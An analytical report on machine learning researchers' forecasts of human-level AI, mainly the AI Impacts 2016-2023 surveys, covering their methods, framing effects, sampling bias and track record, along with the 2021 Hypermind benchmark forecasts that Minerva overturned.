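In 2023 AI Impacts kept the whole list and added authors from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a small trial at the start, in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team then offered it to everyone. The typical respondent took about 16 minutes. About 95% of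 those who started the 2023 survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022.

The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts for the topic. Grace and colleagues found that 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when something like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

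Each person received a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short, so the forecast dates rest on far fewer answers than there were respondents. The HLMI forecast is based on 461 usable answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. The FAOL forecast is based on 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023.

### What the questions asked

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines "could be built" to do the work of "any occupation" better and more cheaply than human workers.

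Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if every employer still hires people. The definitions are very demanding, since a system that did 99% of tasks better than people would not meet either one.

Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out a world war or a ban on research. Before answering the FAOL question, people gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they thought would be among the last to go and dated that too. Each person got only one of the two questions, so the gap of about seventy years between the answers does not mean that individual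 researchers contradicted themselves.

Each question also came in two versions. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened (the "fixed-probabilities" version). The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL (the "fixed-years" version). The 40 was a mistake in the 2016 survey that AI Impacts kept to keep the results comparable. The fixed-years version tends to produce later dates.

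The typical answers are easier to grasp before any processing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median reply to each question in 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
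| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. About one in seven put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, and about one in seven put it at 95% or more.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts turns the replies into a single forecast in four steps:

1. Each respondent's three answers become three points on a graph, with years from now along the bottom and probability up the side. Both versions of the question produce points of this kind.
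2. A computer fits a gamma curve to the points. This is a standard curve that starts at 0% today and climbs toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how early and how steeply it climbs.
3. For every future year, AI Impacts takes the average height of all the curves, with equal weight for each person.
4. The median date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. According to Adamczewski, the worst fits match two of a respondent's answers and miss the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. He tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points and found that they barely changed the overall forecast.

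Averaging the curves matters much more. Suppose there are only two respondents. Ines has a median of 15 years and is nearly certain that HLMI will arrive within 30. Omar has a median of 80 years and is very unsure. With a gamma curve for each of them, the chances are:

| Years from now | Ines | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8% | 11% |
| 21 | 84% | 17% | 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 23% | 61% |
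| 80 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 186 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The average of their two medians is 47.5 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after 21 years, with Ines contributing 42 of the 50 points. Omar has much more influence over the 90% date, which is 186 years away because the average can't reach 90% until his probability reaches 80%.

The two respondents also differ greatly in how much they can change the group's median. If Omar doubles his median to 160 years, the group's median rises from 21 years to about 23. If Ines raises hers from 15 years to 25, the group's median rises to about 32. A published median from this method is therefore most sensitive to people whose probabilities rise steeply around that date, and it can change little even when people who expect the event much later revise their forecasts substantially.

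In the real data, confident early answers shift the averaged curve slightly earlier. In the 2023 responses to the fixed-probabilities version, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the averaged curve for the same group reached 50% in 17 years.

Averaging the years instead doesn't work because a few respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". In 2023 the team entered these answers as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because someone who says "never" counts as 0% at every date.

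For FAOL, the averaged curve describes hardly anyone's opinion. Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average passes 50% in about 2116 because the two clusters roughly balance then. In his reconstruction, it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. He prefers to take the median probability for each year, which gives a narrower range of dates, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

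### The dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

These dates are the same in the January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal version, except that the journal text once gives the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136. The 2016 counts include answers that the team would have removed in later years, such as probabilities that fall over time.

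Many articles give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, because AI Impacts first published a figure of 36.6 years from 2022. When the team compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it reanalyzed the 2022 answers with slightly different code and better data cleaning, and the date became 2060. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is 12 years earlier than the original figure and 13 years earlier than the revised one. Only the 13-year difference compares dates produced by the same analysis.

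In 2016, researchers' median forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away. By 2022 the median had fallen to 38 years, but six of the seven years' difference had passed between the two surveys. In 2023 it was 24 years, a drop of 14 years in little more than one year.

The median forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, leaving it 22 years earlier than in 2016. The 2016 figure comes from fewer than 100 people's answers, so it is hard to say how much of this swing reflects real changes of opinion.

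The years by which researchers saw a 10% chance of HLMI and FAOL were slightly later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey. For HLMI the year went from 2025 to 2027, and for FAOL it was one year later. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought human-level AI was much more likely by the middle of the century than earlier groups had, but they did not think it was more likely within a few years.

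The average probability may have risen by about the same amount for HLMI and FAOL, although the HLMI date fell by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. If the 2022 curve for HLMI rose evenly from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2060, it reached about 33% in 2047, the year that the 2023 survey put at 50%. The same calculation for FAOL also gives about 33%, for 2116. On this rough estimate, the probability rose by about 17 percentage points in both cases, and the FAOL date moved further because its curve is much flatter.

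### Whether the change could be chance

The two surveys drew on different people, so their results would differ somewhat even if opinion in the field had stayed the same. Grace and colleagues accounted for this with Yuen's test, which drops a share of the highest and lowest answers in each survey and compares the averages of the rest, so a few people who wrote "never" can't decide the result.

The trimmed average number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 lower in 2023 than in 2022, with an interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL, it was 37.5 years lower, with an interval of 13 to 62. If there were no real difference between the two years, the chance of a gap this large would be about 1 in 10,000 for HLMI and 1 in 200 for FAOL.

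The tests cover only the fixed-probabilities version, in which people entered a number of years. The published dates of 2047 and 2116 come from curves that combine both versions, and there is no matching test for those curves. The tests also seem to compare the number of years counted from each survey rather than calendar dates. If so, the time between the surveys accounts for about one of the 12.5 years, which makes little difference to a result of this size.

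### Narrow tasks moved much less

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent got four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates in 2023.

Both surveys included 32 of the tasks. The median date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was 1.0 year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that were also comparable with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

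Much of the contrast with HLMI is a matter of distance. In 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, and a task that is eight years away can't move 13 years closer. (The preprint says that all but four tasks met this mark, but it then lists six exceptions, and the journal version corrects the number.) The exceptions had these median waits:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
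|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world by experimenting in it | 12 |
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Do the research for a good machine learning paper and write it | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 27 |

Distance does not explain everything, however, because the forecasts for publishable theorems hardly changed between the surveys, though they were about as far away as HLMI. If HLMI means machines doing every task better than people, proving theorems is presumably one of those tasks, so HLMI should not arrive first. Yet the forecast for solving the famous open problem was 27 years, against 24 for HLMI. Different people answered each question, and perhaps some of them did not count solving such a problem as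 a task for "human workers". Still, it looks as though few respondents got their HLMI date by estimating when machines would master the last of the hardest tasks. More likely they gave an overall impression of how fast AI was moving, and that impression had changed a great deal since 2022.

Grace and colleagues ran the same test on every task and occupation. The table below shows how many years shorter the trimmed average wait was in 2023, again for the fixed-probabilities version only. A minus sign means the wait got longer.

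| Task or occupation | Change in years | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The job that respondents named as one of the last to go | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
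| Prove publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

Among the named occupations, the combined forecast changed most for the respondents' own, with full automation of AI research coming about 25 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents skipped that question more often than any other, though 90% of those who saw it answered. Among the tasks, the forecast for writing a bestselling novel changed most. AI Impacts notes that the expected wait fell by more than half, putting the forecast date at about 2030.

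Seven of the 32 tasks showed a statistically significant change, all toward shorter waits. One or two of 32 tests would probably be significant by chance, so there was some real movement, but for most tasks the data can't distinguish a small change from none. The interval for theorems, for example, is wide enough to include a shift of seven years in either direction.

By October 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made tasks like writing a novel and answering open-ended questions look easier, while laundry, LEGO and truck driving need a body or a vehicle. That would fit the idea that language models changed researchers' minds, but the pattern has exceptions. The expected wait for a robot that can outrun the best human runners over five kilometers fell by 3.5 years, while the wait for a good high school history essay fell by only 1.2 years, which could be chance. Respondents probably already thought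 in 2022 that AI would soon write such an essay, so their forecasts had little room to fall.

### Answers that stayed the same

Answers to other parts of the survey changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share would probably have risen more in 2023 if that year's events had convinced most researchers that their own fields were suddenly speeding up, but the question covers a person's whole time in the area, so one unusual year may not affect the answer much.

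Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but their typical view of what would follow it was about the same. In both years, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, though the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

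The 2023 survey also provides an estimate of the date that doesn't depend on questions about HLMI. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance in that area, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. An area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, so this only loosely supports the earlier HLMI date.

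## How far the change between the surveys can be trusted

Machine learning researchers as a group very probably expected human-level AI sooner in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022. The size of the change is much less certain, because wording the question differently can move the forecast date by more than the thirteen years between the two results. Researchers also have a poor record of forecasting the nearer milestones that anyone can check.

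### Who received the survey and who answered

In 2023, AI Impacts added four publication venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. If people at the new venues expect AI sooner, the combined date would move closer without anyone changing their mind. But Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the whole group, so the new venues can't explain much of the shift.

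Payment may also affect who replies. In *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, lead researcher Grace (2025) writes that the team has tried paying different amounts over the years. A $50 reward probably attracts people with little interest in the future of AI, who would otherwise ignore the email. That should make the sample more typical of the field and less weighted toward enthusiasts.

Most of the people who got the 2023 invitation still didn't reply. The team looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't, and found that some groups were much less likely to take part:

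| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to the average | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | About 9% |
| Women | 66% | About 10% |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | About 10% |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% | About 13% |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% |

These gaps matter only if the missing people hold different views. Citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts, and women were only about a tenth of the sample. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so including more of them would have made the 2023 date slightly earlier than 2047.

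The regional difference also puts a rough limit on how much of the change could come from a different mix of respondents. If the share of Asian-educated respondents rose by ten percentage points between the surveys, the forecast date would move by about one year. Even if their share rose from zero to 100 percent, that would account for only about 11 of the 13 years.

Demographic checks can't show whether people with certain opinions were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a different group of respondents, roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030,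 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The AI Impacts respondents were far less worried and gave much later dates, so people with those views can't have dominated the AI Impacts sample.

A more serious possibility is that ChatGPT made enthusiasts or worried researchers more willing to reply in 2023 than in 2022. No one has tested this directly. But the average probability respondents gave to extreme outcomes, good and bad, fell slightly between the surveys, and an influx of either group would not produce that fall.

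### The same question in different words

The two versions of the HLMI question gave very different results in 2023. The combined curve reached 50% after 17 years for people who estimated a number of years, and after 34 years for those who estimated probabilities for set years. Using only one version would have made the headline date either 2040 or 2057. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

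This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is posed rather than what it asks. The answers to both versions still point to a real shift. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 2022 figure of roughly 37 years, which combined both versions. The set-years version tends to produce later dates, so its own 2022 figure was presumably longer than 37 years.

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger and harder to explain. It was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

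Grace and colleagues suggest that people asked the FAOL question may have given later dates because they had just thought about particular jobs, or because they allowed for disruptions to science, which the HLMI question rules out. They may also have pictured more physical work, or ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

Alexander thinks many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them to Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Small changes in wording most affect people who haven't thought much about a subject, and few of the researchers had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

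Framing effects are a good reason not to treat 2047 as the field's considered judgment. They are a weaker reason to doubt the change since 2022, because AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in both surveys.

### When a bias cancels out

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. In the same way, a survey can give the wrong date in both years and the right difference between them, provided that the error stays the same. Suppose that researchers' real expectation fell from 40 years to 30:

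| | First survey | Second survey | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 40 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| The wording adds 15 years each time | 55 years | 45 years | 10 years |
| The wording doubles every answer | 80 years | 60 years | 20 years |
| Enthusiasts join the second survey and lower its average by 10 years | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years |

An error that adds the same number of years to the answers in both surveys cancels out when they are compared. If the wording instead doubles the answers, the direction of the change is still right but its size is not. The difference between 17 and 34 years looks more like doubling than a fixed addition, so "thirteen years sooner" partly reflects AI Impacts' wording.

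A bias that appears only in the second survey is worse, because it could create a change where there was none. A different mix of respondents could cause such a bias, and so could a change in how people understood the same words. After a year of ChatGPT, "every task" may have made people think more of writing and programming, and less of plumbing, than it had in 2022. That could explain part of the shift in HLMI. The FAOL date also moved closer, but the same explanation works less well there, because people had to consider truck drivers and surgeons before they gave a date.

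### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts' surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning that each one draws a new sample from the field. They can't show whether individuals changed their minds, and the average can stay the same while many people's forecasts move in opposite directions.

A panel study surveys the same people again, so it can separate changes in people's views from changes in who responded. But many people don't answer the second time, and the panel leaves out anyone who has joined the field since the first survey. That excludes a lot of people in machine learning, where the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years.

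For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in late 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their earlier HLMI answers. The team also surveyed a new group of NeurIPS and ICML authors, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts.

| | Date in 2016 | Date in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |
| A new sample each time | 2058 | 2060 |

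The 2016 date for the full sample is 2058 here, not 2061, because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by a different method.

The fresh samples suggest that opinion hardly changed, but the combined date from the 49 people who answered twice was 14 years later the second time. With so few people, that shift was not statistically significant. When each version of the question was tested separately, the change was significant for people who gave probabilities for set years (p = 0.03) but not for those who gave years (p = 0.86).

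The apparent stability of the fresh samples is also doubtful, because the definition had changed. The 2019 group gave a date for machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 group had given a date for every task. The 2019 target was easier, so its date should have been earlier if opinion had stayed the same. It wasn't, which hints that researchers had become a little more cautious, as the panel answers also suggest.

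No dataset matches individual researchers' answers in 2022 with their answers in 2023. The 13-year shift is therefore good evidence that views across the field changed, but weaker evidence that GPT-4, or anything else, changed the minds of particular researchers.

### How the earlier answers turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI yet, but the surveys also include dozens of narrower milestones. In 2023, Alexander and two other judges decided which of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones AI had reached, and Alexander compared the dates with the researchers' median forecasts.

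The 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players at Angry Birds. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which Alexander scored as exactly right.

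The 2022 answers did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of AI reaching them so early. Some of these had been reached before the survey began. An AI system called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

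ChatGPT met five of the nine milestones a few months after the survey closed. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so the right answer for all five was zero years.

| Milestone | Years away, according to the 2022 median | Fall in the average wait by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 5 | 0.9 |
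| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 4 | 1.6 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 2.3 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 10 | 5.0 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 9 | 1.8 |

The last column comes from the trimmed averages that AI Impacts used to compare the two surveys. If researchers had agreed with Alexander's judges, the waits should have fallen to about zero by October 2023. Most fell by only a year or two, and only the changes for the two kinds of open question were statistically significant. The more likely explanation is that many respondents disagreed that ChatGPT answers questions "better than an expert" when it also makes things up. It is also possible that many had not noticed what it could do.

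Such disagreements affect the whole exercise. Zhang and colleagues count beating professional testers at all Atari games as met in March 2020, by a DeepMind program called Agent57. Only five or six months earlier, their respondents had forecast it for 2024. Alexander lists almost the same milestone as unmet in 2023. He is also inconsistent between his own two tables. When he scores the 2016 answers, he dates speech transcription to 2022 and turning a video into a 3D scene to 2021, but he marks both as unmet when he scores the 2022 answers. If they were unmet, the 2016 tally becomes four early and six late, which still shows no clear bias.

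A bigger problem with comparing the two tallies is that no milestone in the 2022 survey could have been overdue when Alexander scored it in 2023. The earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds, so the result of "nine early, none late" was partly bound to happen. The five ChatGPT milestones also came from a single system, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five independent errors.

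Even so, the researchers surveyed in 2022 clearly underestimated language models. The timing of the scoring doesn't explain why they dated a 2019 poker result eight years too late. They were also bad at judging which tasks were easiest. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

### A comfortable distance

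Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. He suggests that researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty. An answer of six years might mean "hard, but people are making progress", whether the survey takes place in 2016 or 2022. If the milestone is reached in 2023, the first group's forecast is off by one year and the second group's by five, although both gave the same answer.

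Comparing the dates in the two surveys can test this. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date would have stayed the same if researchers had kept to their original dates, and moved six years later if they had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The median change was a delay of three years, halfway between the two.

The 2022 answers contain another sign of this habit. Of the 32 median dates in Alexander's table, 16 are exactly five years after the survey and six are exactly ten years after. The answers are therefore too coarse to separate a task three years away from one six years away. This doesn't prove that people gave the question no thought, since they naturally use round numbers when they estimate years.

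But repetition can't explain the largest changes. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved 29 years earlier for proving publishable theorems, 24 years earlier for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 14 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel. Zhang and colleagues had already found large shifts in the same direction on all three in 2019, even though they set a stricter condition by asking when AI would achieve each milestone in public.

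A tendency to repeat a familiar number of years explains the HLMI answers even less well. Researchers who repeated their 2022 answer of 38 years would have given a date of about 2061 in 2023, instead of 2047. If people do have this tendency, the fall to 24 years is more striking, because something had to overcome it.

The milestone scores provide only limited evidence about the accuracy of HLMI forecasts. In the 2019 survey, researchers who gave earlier dates for the milestones did not give significantly earlier dates for human-level AI. A group could be wrong about essays and poker and still be roughly right about HLMI, or the reverse.

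### The 2023 forecasts so far

The 2023 respondents gave AI at least even odds of building a payment website from scratch by 2028, and of downloading and fine-tuning a language model by then, both without human help after the instructions. These dates don't look too early, given how quickly AI has progressed on software. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

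The forecasts for mathematics look much worse. In 2023, researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and solve a famous open problem in 2050. AI has since advanced so quickly that both dates look far too late. By July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel long before it could prove publishable theorems, and that order now looks doubtful.

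Whether AI has met either milestone in full depends on conditions that a news report of a proof may not settle:

- For theorems, the system must work "routinely and autonomously" and produce results that top journals would publish. It must also come up with the theorems itself, so proving a statement that a mathematician supplies is not enough.
- For the open problem, people may give the system a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. The system must then solve one "without more input from humans". A proof would not count if mathematicians had suggested the approach or repaired a faulty step along the way.

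The survey's definition of feasibility has the opposite effect, because under it the date used for scoring can be up to a year before the proof itself.

By 2025, other experts already expected faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given even odds of a result by 2050, which is not far from the view of the more doubtful quarter. The most confident quarter expected a result at least ten years sooner.

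As with the 2022 answers, it is too soon to score these answers fairly as a whole. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2045, a forecast of 2045 will have been too late, but no one can show that the forecast was too early until that year has passed.

### Expert surveys since 2023

Another round of the same survey would be the best test of whether the 2023 shift lasted. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were still "coming soon", and they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026.

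The closest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, who answer new questions every month alongside a group of superforecasters. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

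The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so it is not directly comparable with the 2047 date for HLMI. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply a probability of AGI of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057.

That date is close to the researchers' 2060 forecast from 2022, although the panel's target is easier. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person. HLMI, the researchers' target, requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people.

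The difference between the two results could mean that the optimism of 2023 had faded, but it could also come from any of three differences between the surveys. The experts were predicting when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could take years longer than building it. They also include many people who don't do machine learning research, and they did not have to assume that science continues without disruption.

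The institute also has answers from the same people at two different times, which AI Impacts lacks for 2022 and 2023. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the effect they expected AI to have on society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But most people's ratings changed little, with 15% rising by more than one point and 11% falling by more than one point.

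80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. According to the review, none of the groups is especially reliable. But they were chosen in very different ways and still moved in the same direction, so the 2023 shift is unlikely to have been an accident of one survey's sample. Whether machine learning researchers still expect HLMI by about 2047 will remain unknown until AI Impacts publishes its 2024 results or runs the survey again.

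## Benchmark forecasts made in 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who had helped create MATH and MMLU, commissioned benchmark forecasts on Hypermind in August 2021. Unlike the forecasts of HLMI, these could soon be checked against results.

### How the contest worked

Forecasters had until the end of September 2021 to enter their predictions for each 30 June from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest used two vision tests. In Something Something v2, a system must recognize what is happening in short video clips. The other test used small images from CIFAR-10, slightly altered to fool the system.

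A score counted if a paper or a laboratory's official announcement reported it by the deadline, even if the model stayed private. On MATH, a system could write out its working but not use a calculator.

Steinhardt's group offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, spread over the four years, with more money for the later dates. Forecasters entered a probability distribution for each score. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 90%.

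Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts for each benchmark. Planned Obsolescence (2023), a blog about AI, calls them superforecasters, but anyone could sign up.

For MATH, where the record was 6.9%, the crowd predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote that he had expected the problems to stay hard for AI in the near future, but that a forecast above 50% by 2025 had changed his mind considerably. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong track record who entered the contest, predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU.

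### The results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Highest score on that date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They expected the MMLU record, then roughly 50%, to rise by about 7 points, and it rose by nearly 18.

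The vision forecasts were much closer. Video recognition improved slightly faster than expected, while robustness to altered images improved slightly more slowly and finished less than four points below its forecast. Steinhardt found the robustness result somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving faster than their safety, though a small miss on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

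Both vision results fell within the forecasters' 90% ranges, which run from the 5th percentile to the 95th, but the MATH and MMLU results were above the ranges forecast for them. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside their ranges would have been about one in twenty. One advance in language models could raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the results were not really independent, and the chance for well-calibrated forecasters was somewhat higher than that.

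Bad luck is a poor explanation for the MATH result, though, because the score was so far outside the forecast range. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought any score above 20% was extremely unlikely. If they had kept their median of 12.7% but allowed a 10% chance of a score above 40%, they would have accounted for the result as an unlikely event. Instead they had almost ruled it out, so they were wrong about how fast scores could rise as well as about the most likely score.

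### How Minerva reached 50%

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). To make it, Google took PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model it had presented in April 2022, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Developers often strip out mathematical symbols when they clean training text, but Google kept them, so the model could learn from intact formulas.

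The researchers put several worked solutions in the prompt before each new problem, which led Minerva to write out its own steps. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. They also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. In the marble problem described earlier, the right answer is seven. If 30 of 100 attempts give seven and the other 70 are scattered over a dozen wrong answers, majority voting still selects seven.

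Without voting, Minerva still scored 33.6%, more than two and a half times the forecast, so voting explains only part of the forecasters' error. PaLM and the finished Minerva both appeared after entries had closed, and the few MATH results available in 2021 came from models that answered without chain-of-thought prompting or voting.

Minerva passed 50% with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, far fewer than the 10³⁵ that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated a score of 40% would require. Their view that progress would depend on new algorithms looks more accurate in hindsight, since much of Minerva's gain came from better training data and better ways of using the model.

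The researchers tested whether Minerva had memorized the problems, which would make its score less meaningful. They took 100 problems that a smaller version had answered correctly and with the most agreement between attempts, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. When they checked the smaller model's answers by hand, about 8% of the correct ones used faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. Even if the same was true of the full model, discounting those answers would leave its score far above the forecast.

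### A difference of one day

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the *Minerva* result on Google's research blog on 30 June 2022, the day the Hypermind question closed. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. Until then, the published record was 6.9%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest would have seemed to show that people expected too much of AI.

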